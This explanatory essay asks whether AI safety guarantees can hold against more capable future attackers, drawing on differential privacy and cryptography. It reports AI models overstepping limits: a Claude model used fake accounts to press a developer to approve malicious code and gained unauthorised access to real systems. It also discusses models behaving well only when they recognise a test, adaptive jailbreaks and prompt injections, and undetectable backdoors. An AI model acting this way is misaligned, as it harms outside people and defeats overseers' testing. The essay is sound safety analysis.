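# Safety guarantees for AI that hold against future, more capable attackers

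## What does differential privacy promise, and why does the promise not depend on the attacker?

AI developers give assurances that a model will not help someone make a weapon, that it will not work against its operators, and that intruders cannot take it over. Most of these assurances rest on tests in which someone attacked the system and failed. A better attacker may succeed a year later, and the earlier result then counts for little. Can a developer give an assurance that would still hold against a stronger attacker?

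Computer scientists have this kind of guarantee for a narrower problem, publishing statistics about people. A randomised procedure is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor, apart from a small allowance in some versions. Cynthia Dwork, then at Microsoft Research, and several colleagues proposed differential privacy in 2006. According to NIST, the US standards agency, large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since deployed it. The guarantee holds against attackers with any amount of computing power and any outside knowledge, now or later, because the definition does not refer to the attacker at all. In return, it covers less than most people would first ask for.

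### Why removing names failed

Data holders used to protect people by deleting names, addresses and identity numbers and publishing the rest. The film-rental company Netflix did this when it released the ratings of 500,000 subscribers for a contest to improve film recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) compared those records with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database and identified the Netflix records of known users of that site, revealing their apparent political preferences.

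The attack works because each subscriber has rated only a tiny share of the catalogue, so a handful of films, especially obscure ones, is enough to single out one person. The algorithm scores every published record by how well it fits what the attacker already knows, and it still works when dates are off by up to 14 days and some ratings are wrong. According to Schneier on Security's *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't* (2007), eight ratings, two of them possibly false, were enough to single out 99 percent of the records.

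A more careful publisher might have tried k-anonymity, which means coarsening the data until every combination of identifying attributes occurs in at least k records. But the protection then depends on the publisher's guess, made in advance, about which attributes an attacker could know. For film ratings, nobody can tell which those are, because a colleague may know about one film and a sister about another. A rating that identifies one subscriber may also be one that another subscriber wants to keep secret.

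Such guesses also become outdated. On December 4, 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Within a day, Li had contacted the company with a working attack, described in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026). Li used language models with web search on the 24 interviews in which scientists described published work, and matched six of them to specific publications, at less than $0.50 and about four minutes per transcript. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to having their transcripts released and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". In February, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) estimated that its agent had identified at least nine of the 125 scientists. By October, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026)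 had reported 43 verified matches across the whole set of interviews.

The three counts do not establish a trend, since the teams attacked different subsets and had to check their matches by hand. To get firmer numbers, Wen and Li built 822 synthetic interviews around real people whose identities they knew. When they masked the named entities in a sample of transcripts whose subjects models had identified, at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of them. Lermen and colleagues attribute the change more to cost than to skill, because the models use clues that a good investigator would also notice. Li adds that the interviewees may become easier to identify as their unfinished papers are published, even without a new attack.

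Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, reviewed a decade of this research and wrote that "attacks only get better with time". They concluded that database privacy should rest on provable guarantees, because the absence of a known attack is weak evidence of privacy.

Publishing only totals does not solve the problem either. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014), the standard textbook, gives the example of two questions to a medical database: how many people have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Each question covers a large group, but subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether Mr. X has the trait. Because exact answers that seem harmless separately can together disclose private information, every useful differentially private procedure must use randomness.

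### The definition

Two datasets D and D′ are neighbouring if they differ in one person's data. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output: a number, a table, a whole report. M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The left side is the probability that the output is in S when the procedure runs on D. The right side contains the same probability for D′. Both probabilities come only from the random choices inside M, which the data holder controls. S can be any collection of outputs, such as every table that would lead an insurer to reject a particular applicant.

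Epsilon (ε) sets the permitted factor, e^ε, where e is about 2.718. With ε = 0, the output has the same distribution whatever any one person's record contains, so it carries no information about anyone and is useless as a statistic. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105. Because D and D′ are interchangeable, the limit works in both directions, so one person's data can't make any output much more or much less likely. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues advise thinking of ε as a small constant no larger than 1.

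Delta (δ) is a small additional probability by which the factor may be exceeded. The strict version of the definition sets it to zero. Otherwise it must be tiny, and Bun (2017), in *A Teaser for Differential Privacy*, mentions 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, as a practical value. To see why, suppose a procedure picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record, including their name. Changing one record affects the output only if that record is picked, so the procedure satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it exposes someone every time it runs.

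*A Note on Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) uses that procedure to show why the definition limits the ratio of the two probabilities. A limit on only their difference would allow the procedure, but a ratio bound rules it out. A ratio bound limits any event's probability to a fixed multiple of its probability under a reference distribution, which here is the distribution of outputs on the neighbouring dataset. When δ is zero, an event that could not happen with the neighbouring dataset cannot happen with the real one either.

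### A survey with two coins

Randomised response, a survey technique that Stanley Warner published in 1965, satisfies the definition. Suppose a surveyor wants to know how many people have broken some law. Each respondent flips a fair coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip a second coin and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is.

Someone whose true answer is yes will say yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no will say yes with probability 1/4. Any yes could therefore have come from the coin, so it doesn't prove that the respondent's true answer is yes. The probabilities of saying no are reversed, so the largest ratio between the two cases is 3, which gives ε = ln 3, about 1.1, with δ = 0.

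The surveyor still gets a usable statistic. If a share p of the population has broken the law, the expected share of yes answers is 1/4 + p/2, so if 30 percent answer yes, the estimated true share is 10 percent. By Bun's formula, the coins add an error with a standard deviation of about 0.87 percentage points, or 87 people, in a survey of 10,000.

If respondents trust the data holder with their true answers, the published count can be much more accurate for the same ε. The holder counts the true answers and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. One person's record changes the true count by at most one, so if the curve falls by a factor of e^ε per unit of distance, that person's data can make any published value at most e^ε times as likely. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 1.3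 people at ε = ln 3, regardless of the survey's size.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a respondent broke the law, then sees that the respondent answered yes in the coin survey. Among 1,000 such people, 75 of the 100 guilty and 225 of the 900 innocent would say yes, so the attacker's belief rises to 75 in 300, or 25 percent. After a no, it would fall to about 3.6 percent. A yes changes the odds of guilt from 1:9 to 3:9, and in general the odds change by at most a factor of e^ε. The table gives the highest belief an attacker can reach when δ is zero and only this person's answer bears on the question.

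| Belief beforehand | ε = 0.1 | ε = ln 3 (two coins) | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 60% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 25% | 94% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 75% | 99.3% |

The theorem holds at ε = 5 just as it does at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 5 an attacker can become nearly certain whether a person's data was included. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends as much on the value of ε as on the proof.

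### Where the attacker drops out

Nothing in the table depends on how clever the attacker is. This is easy to see in the survey example, because the output is a single word and an attacker can use Bayes' rule to learn everything it reveals. It is less obvious when the output is a large published table and the attacker has a data centre. The argument has three parts.

The inequality compares the probability distributions of M's outputs on D and on D′. Those distributions are facts about the procedure and its random choices. The data holder can work them out before publishing anything, and they do not change afterwards. Most encryption is different, since an attacker with enough computing power could try every key.

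Next, consider what an attack is. The attacker takes the output and turns it into a conclusion, such as "this patient has diabetes". However elaborate the method, it amounts to a rule A from outputs to conclusions. Choose any set T of conclusions and gather all the outputs from which A would arrive at one of them; mathematicians write this set as A⁻¹(T). The attacker reaches a conclusion in T exactly when the output falls in A⁻¹(T). But A⁻¹(T) is a set of outputs, and the definition already covers every set of outputs. So

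Pr[A(M(D)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(D) ∈ A⁻¹(T)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ A⁻¹(T)] + δ = e^ε · Pr[A(M(D′)) ∈ T] + δ.

An attacker who also makes random choices is picking at random among such rules, and since the bound holds for each rule, it holds for the average. Therefore no computation on a released output can weaken the bound without further access to the protected data, which is called the post-processing property. The proof doesn't depend on how long A takes to run, so A could be a glance at the table, a century of computation, or an AI system that nobody has built yet. Dwork and Roth therefore claim protection against "adversaries of arbitrary computational power" for nearly all the procedures in their book.

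The same argument covers side information, meaning anything the attacker knows or will learn from elsewhere. *Dealing with Linkage Attacks using Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that linking an output to an outside database is one more computation on that output, and the rule A can include the entire Internet Movie Database or a database compiled in 2040. If Netflix had published through a differentially private procedure, the attacker would still have had the film database, but it would have helped almost as much against a person whose ratings were missing from the Netflix data as against one whose ratings were in it.

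Some side information is vaguer than a database, such as hunches, family knowledge, or a sense of which illnesses go together. Kasiviswanathan and Smith account for this by letting the attacker's prior beliefs be any probability distribution over possible datasets. The attacker sees an output and updates by Bayes' rule. They compare the updated beliefs if the attacker assumes M ran on the real data with the updated beliefs if the attacker assumes a default value had replaced one person's record. For δ = 0, they prove that the probabilities of any event under the two sets of beliefs differ by at most e^ε − 1, for every prior, every output and every person. In their paraphrase of an idea from Dwork and Frank McSherry, the attacker "draws the same conclusions whether or not my data is included".

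At ε = 0.1 the permitted difference is about 0.105. At ε = ln 3 the expression equals 2, so the theorem rules nothing out, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The limit on odds in the coin survey is still informative at that ε. The guarantee is also weaker when δ is above zero. Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that this version still implies a Bayesian guarantee of this kind, but with a chance of failure that grows with the number of people times the square root of δ, so δ has to be well below one over the square of the number of people. They also note that this result covers only attackers whose prior beliefs bear some relation to the real data.

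*Dealing with Linkage Attacks* adds the condition that the dataset's rows be independent samples from a population. Neither the definition nor the proof above requires this, but independence does affect what a person can conclude from the inequality. If four members of a family share a genetic trait, removing one record hides little, because the other three still point to the trait. Applying the definition four times, once per relative, limits the joint effect of all four records to a factor of e^(4ε). In the two-coin example that factor is 81, so the family has almost no protection as a group.

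Privacy losses from repeated releases of the same data add up in a similar way, so two releases with parameter ε each can have a combined parameter of 2ε. If a data holder keeps answering questions indefinitely, the total eventually becomes too large for the guarantee to offer any meaningful protection.

### Harm to people who never took part

Differential privacy compares a world with a person's data to a world without it. A more natural comparison is between the world before publication and the world after. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without that access. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) proves that no useful database can meet this standard, a result from joint work with Moni Naor.

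Her example is the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose that Gross's exact height is sensitive, that a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and that an attacker has learned that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little about her height on its own, but the attacker can combine it with the published average to calculate her height exactly. This works even if Gross is not in the database, and without any Lithuanian woman's record leaking.

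The theorem extends this to any publishing procedure and any notion of a privacy breach, under some technical conditions, mainly that the output is informative. The proof constructs the damaging side information. Someone who knows the data picks a secret about a person and writes it as a string of bits. They predict the answers that users will learn from the database, derive an equally long string of nearly random bits from those answers, and combine the two strings bit by bit, as in a one-time pad. They give the result to the attacker, to whom it looks like noise until the published answers reveal the key. Adding random error to those answers does not help, because the key can be derived in a way that gives the same bits for any answers close to the true ones, so differentially private statistics are as exposed to this construction as any others.

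Encryption avoids the problem because the intended reader has a key and the eavesdropper does not, so the encrypted message can be completely useless to the eavesdropper. A published statistic gives the same information to the researcher who is meant to learn from it and to the attacker who is not, and the two may be the same person.

The proof uses contrived side information, but the same kind of harm can arise in realistic cases. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker and a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows he smokes now expects higher medical costs and may raise his premiums. The study has hurt him, but it would have hurt him just as much if he had refused to take part, because the finding rests on thousands of other people. Dwork, Smith and colleagues don't count such inferences as privacy attacks, because the purpose of statistics is to discover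 facts about populations.

Dwork responded to her own theorem by changing the promise. Under differential privacy, the data holder promises each person that any consequence will be nearly as likely whether or not they take part. Suppose the smoker's chance of a higher premium would be 10 percent if he stayed out of the study. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, taking part can raise it to at most about 11 percent. With ε = ln 3, the ceiling is 30 percent, and he might reasonably refuse to take part. The same arithmetic applies to every consequence that results from the published output, including ones nobody has thought of, so he does not need to know who will read the study or what they will be able to do with it.

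The data holder limits the harm that a person's own data adds. The promise does not cover the harm the person would face without contributing data, which can be great. A smoker who never wanted insurers to learn the link between smoking and cancer gets nothing from a limit on his own contribution to the discovery. Dwork's theorem shows that no definition can protect him from every such inference and still leave the study worth publishing.

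## What does passing today's tests say about tomorrow's attackers?

Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 requests for dangerous help and the model refuses them all. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than that. More generally, if n trials produce no failures, the bound is roughly 3/n.

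If a million such requests arrive each day, the bound allows up to 300 failures a day, though the true rate may well be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three million clean trials, and to lower it to one a year, about 1.1 billion.

More trials help only if future requests resemble the tested ones. The p in the formula is the chance that a request drawn at random from some source makes the model fail. Ordinary users' requests may resemble random draws from that source, but an attacker searches for requests that make the model fail. If one possible prompt in a trillion gets past the model, a random sample of 10,000 would almost certainly miss it. The true failure rate would be far below the bound of 3 in 10,000, yet anyone who found that prompt could succeed every time they used it.

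In differential privacy, the data holder controls the random choices. The probabilities in a test, however, come largely from how the inputs are chosen, and after release the attacker chooses the inputs.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers know this, so they also test models with deliberate attacks, but the result depends on which attacks they try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences for language models. Some defend against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content that its developer has forbidden. Others defend against prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email or file that the model reads for a user. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using large amounts of computing power, and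 succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

Against two of the prompt-injection defences, a benchmark's fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while an adapted automated search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The team also ran a contest with over 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted, including ones where the fixed attacks had always failed.

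The defences were the same in both rounds of testing, and the original figures may have been accurate for the attacks tried at the time. Nasr and colleagues blame the common practice of reusing prompts that worked against earlier models, or running general-purpose automated attacks on a small budget. However, Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence in isolation, so their figures don't measure how well a product with several layers of defence would hold up. Some of their attacks also needed access to a model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have.

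A failed attack proves much less about a defence than a successful one, which proves the defence is weak. In *Pinky Promise or Ironclad*, Szyller (2026) grants that auditing a system by attacking it helps catch implementation bugs and flawed assumptions, but objects that it gives no bound because "it assumes you're the best attacker".

### Planted behaviour that no efficient test can find

A more thorough search would narrow this gap, but some failures would escape any practical amount of searching. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a model whose trainer is dishonest. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a system that approves or rejects loans. The system does well on all the bank's test data, but the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden way to control the decision. The company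 can tell any customer how to alter a few minor digits of the requested amount so that the system approves the loan.

The construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The company takes an honestly trained model and adds a check. If the minor details of an application encode a valid signature on the rest of it, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer. The bank could detect the backdoor only by submitting an application with a valid signature, which it would have to forge. As long as the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm that only queries the model can find an input on which the honest and backdoored versions differ. Even a tester who has seen several doctored applications can't produce a new one.

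An algorithm is "efficient" here if its running time does not grow too fast with the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited computing power could try every input. Cryptography, which usually protects defenders from attackers with limited computing power, here protects the attacker from a similarly limited tester.

A tester who could read the model's code might spot the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second kind of construction, for two simple types of neural network, that survives full inspection. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. Under standard assumptions about hard mathematical problems, no efficient algorithm can tell the result from an honest model, even given the weights and training data. If a training method admits such a backdoor, anyone trying to certify that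 a finished model resists small malicious changes to its inputs may be unable to tell a model that is vulnerable on every input from one that is vulnerable on none.

The theorem shows that someone can plant such backdoors deliberately. It gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces them, and the second construction does not cover large language models. The theorem also may not help an outsider who can only slip bad examples into the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made that way would probably be detectable, and, judging by its title, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

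A client could also try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The client could demand proof that the provider ran the training correctly with properly generated random numbers, but this adds a lot of computation and works only when the provider supplies only computing power, not expertise. Training the model further does not remove the signature-based backdoor. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt a trigger if the client knows roughly how large the trigger's changes are, but a provider who knows the client's plan can design the backdoor to survive the noise.

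### Models that recognise a test

The absence of a test could serve as the trigger for a backdoor. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will produce clean results, even without cryptography or a dishonest trainer. Suppose a model recognises 99 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 100 of 10,000 clean trials then show how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its real failure rate is therefore 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent, or up to 30,000 failures in a million uses. The developer cannot make this correction without knowing how often the model recognises a test.

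A dispute over an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, shows how hard that is to establish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations predict good behaviour in tests but different behaviour outside them, so good test results alone can't settle the disagreement.

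Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) raises a related problem. Companies report results on tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend), but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

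Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real setting for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during exercises. The instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious. The second search is much better evidence than the first, though it too covers only the transcripts that Anthropic included and the signs of trouble that its scan could detect.

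### Forecasting rare failures

Testing examines the system that people will use, including mistakes that nobody thought to put in a mathematical model. It is useful even if it can't anticipate every determined attacker, because most requests don't come from one. Testers can also learn much more from a few thousand trials than whether anything went wrong.

A model's answers vary at random, so a request with a 0.1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer will almost always look safe if a tester tries it only once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. Even small probabilities matter when a model receives many requests. If each of a million requests had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one would be about 63 percent.

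The researchers measure this probability p for every request in a sample and track how the highest values grow with sample size. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p). For the most dangerous requests, the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed a given score falls roughly along a straight line as that score rises. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst request in a much larger set would be.

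For misuse, forecasts of the risk at 90,000 requests, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. In the main test of the single most dangerous request, 72 percent of forecasts across all sample sizes and models were that close, and 34 percent were too low. A simpler statistical model, used for comparison, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time. The method also worked for a second kind of failure, in which a model answering multiple-choice questions picks options that would increase its power or keep it from being switched off.

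These forecasts can show a developer before release that a failure is likely to appear at scale, even if no test has produced it. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test with no failures gives no indication of where below 3/n the true rate lies. Later work has tried to make the measurements more efficient. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. It steers a model towards harmful answers so that they turn up more often, then corrects for the steering when calculating their original probability.

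Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts assume future requests will come from the same distribution as the sample, and that the simulated attackers in their misuse experiments did not adapt to the model's replies. They tested increases in the number of requests of up to three orders of magnitude, while models in use handle billions of requests a day. They suggest continually updating the forecasts from real traffic. This would help with gradual changes in how people use a model, but it would help less against an attacker who finds a new technique and needs to use it only once.

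### Arguments that rest on limited ability

Developers have also begun to combine test results with other evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An early attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. For instance, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and has gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other controls would probably stop much of the harm if it is wrong about alignment.

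This is better than a list of passed tests because readers can see which claims the conclusion depends on and challenge those, and one weak piece of evidence need not invalidate the whole case. But the conclusion is still a judgement about particular models and safeguards, and parts of the evidence can be wrong for a long time before anyone notices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, says Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier (an automatic filter) relevant to chemical and biological risks. Anthropic also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

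METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They described their own review as "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication.

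A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied on limited model capabilities. These can be a good reason to call a model low-risk today, and may be the best reason available for current models. But they are a property of the potential attacker, which in this case is the model. A more capable successor could have the same training, safeguards and clean test results, and the argument would no longer apply to it.

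METR also can't count on noticing when the argument stops working. In November, a month after the review, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

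## Which attackers can a guarantee cover?

METR's agreement that Anthropic's models were low-risk rested mainly on the models' limits, so it stops applying as they improve. A lasting guarantee needs a threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do, see and know, and of what counts as success) that will still fit future attackers. Cryptographers have long written "every attacker" into their theorems. In some theorems this includes attackers with unlimited computing power, but in most it covers only those who cannot carry out more than some enormous number of computing steps. Security engineers, who also have to worry about burglars and bribed employees, usually describe an attacker by staff, budget and access instead of trying to cover every attacker.

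### Unlimited computing power

The one-time pad is the simplest scheme that is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Suppose an investor wants to send a broker the word SELL, and the two have already privately agreed on a key of four random letters, QWFK. They number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. The investor adds each key letter to the message letter in the same position, subtracting 26 whenever the sum exceeds 25.

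| Message | S (18) | E (4) | L (11) | L (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Q (16) | W (22) | F (5) | K (10) |
| Sent | I (8) | A (0) | Q (16) | V (21) |

The broker subtracts the key and reads SELL. An eavesdropper who intercepts IAQV can try all 456,976 four-letter keys. The key QWFK gives SELL, but MAIC gives WAIT, and every other four-letter string also comes up exactly once. Since all keys were equally likely, the eavesdropper learns nothing about which message was sent. If they thought beforehand that SELL was 30 percent likely, they still think so.

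The probability of sending IAQV is 1 in 456,976 whatever the message, so the differential privacy parameters ε and δ are both zero. Those values would make a published statistic useless, but the investor can use them because the broker has the key.

Even this guarantee is narrow. The eavesdropper still learns that the message has four letters. Someone who can alter the transmission and correctly guesses that it says SELL can, without knowing the key, shift the letters so that the broker reads WAIT.

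Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1949 that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages, so the key must be at least as long as the message. If the key had only three letters, there would be 17,576 keys. An eavesdropper who tried them all would end up with at most 17,576 candidate messages and could rule out at least 96 percent of the four-letter strings. The investor also can't reuse the key, because subtracting one intercepted message from another would cancel it and leave the difference between the two texts. To send a gigabyte this way, the two parties must first exchange a gigabyte of random key by some other safe route.

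Differential privacy in its standard form also covers attackers with unlimited computing power, but it requires the data holder to accept less accurate results, where the one-time pad requires a long key. Neither guarantee covers attackers with unlimited access. Someone who photographs the key can decrypt the message, and someone who copies the raw data bypasses differential privacy. Both guarantees also need real randomness. If software stretches a short random seed into a long key, or into the noise for a published table, an attacker who can try every seed may be able to undo the protection.

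### Bounded computing power

Almost all encryption in use deliberately stretches a short key to cover a longer message. The standard cipher AES can protect a very long message with a 128-bit key. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key and keep the one that produced readable text, so the designers rely on attackers having too little computing power to do this.

Cryptographers measure this margin in bits. A scheme has n bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. A machine a million times faster would reduce the margin by only 20 bits.

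A key's strength in bits can be lower than its length. RSA, a widely used method, lets anyone encrypt with a published key, while only the holder of a private key can decrypt. The published key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who can find those primes can work out the private key. Factoring the product is much quicker than trying every possible private key, so an 862-bit RSA key has a strength of only about 74 bits, according to *New RSA number factored*.

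A strength in bits describes the best known attack. To reason about unknown attacks, cryptographers use a security reduction, which is a method for turning any successful attack on a scheme into a solution to some problem X. If such a method exists, breaking the scheme is at least as hard as solving X.

Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme has a reduction short enough to follow with small numbers. Its public key, N, is the product of two primes. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. Suppose a machine can decrypt, meaning that it can find a number whose square leaves a given remainder. Its owner can then use it to factor N.

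Let N be 77. The owner picks a number at random, say 10, whose square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The owner gives the machine 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23 (10, 32, 45 and 67), and nothing in the input shows which one the owner picked. If the machine returns 32, the owner subtracts 10 and gets 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. If it returns 45, the difference is 35, which shares the factor 7. If it returns 10 or 67, the owner learns no factor and tries again with a new random number. Each attempt succeeds half the time, and finding a common factor is quick even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

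The machine's owner could use it to factor N whether it is a clever algorithm or an AI system that nobody has built yet. Decryption is therefore infeasible as long as factoring N is. The post-processing argument for differential privacy also holds whatever method the attacker uses, but it doesn't depend on a condition like the hardness of factoring. Factoring would also break RSA, but nobody has shown that breaking RSA requires factoring.

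The threat model matters here too, because Rabin's proof covers eavesdroppers but not attackers who can ask for decryptions. If the holder of the private key decrypts messages that outsiders choose and returns the results, an outsider can follow the proof's method for factoring N, using the key holder as the decrypting machine.

A reduction also leaves open whether X is hard. A proof that factoring is hard would settle whether P equals NP, which was still an open question in December 2026 (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). The evidence that factoring is hard is that many people have tried to factor large numbers quickly and failed. Failed attempts are weak evidence here, as they are for an AI model, but the reduction makes them count for more because it replaces every possible attack on a scheme with a single exact problem, which anyone can work on and which mathematicians have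 studied for decades.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and to evolve. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most cryptographers would agree with her. Until recently, though, all of that scrutiny came from people.

### The assumptions in 2026

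HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break RSA if they were large enough. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack. The one researcher who supervised it was a theoretical computer scientist by background, had no expertise in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

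The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For a small version, HAWK-256, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, recovery would take less than five minutes instead of nearly 600 years. Larger keys are still impractical to recover, but the designers would have to double the key size to restore the original strength, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack on July 28.

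No deployed system used HAWK, and Anthropic points out that reviewing candidates in public is meant to catch such flaws. An earlier candidate, SIKE, had a worse flaw and could be broken in an hour on a laptop. HAWK still shows how a computational guarantee can fail even when the attacker needs no more computing power than the designers allowed for. The problem behind the scheme was easier than anyone had known for the particular mathematical object that HAWK used.

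The autumn's factoring records are a different kind of event, which the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes to faster engineering, with no mathematical breakthrough. The previous record, set in 2020, was the 829-bit number RSA-250, which took about 2,700 years of processor time to factor, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). In early September 2026, Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260. On September 19, Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896* (2026). He had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele. *Is RSA broken?* also lists the 895-bit RSA-270 among the year's results and gives the same explanation for it.

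RSA keys in use today typically have at least 2,048 bits. By the site's extrapolation, factoring one would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring the 896-bit number and would take roughly a trillion GPU-years. Cryptographers expect old key sizes to be broken as hardware and software improve, so they choose new ones accordingly. Each doubling of the attacker's computing power reduces security by one bit. Nobody can plan for an attack on the assumption itself in this way. One such attack reduced HAWK-256's security by 26 bits at once, as much as if the attacker's computers had become 67 million times faster.

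An assumption can also weaken without any key becoming easier to break. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the main US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on such problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that two central problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

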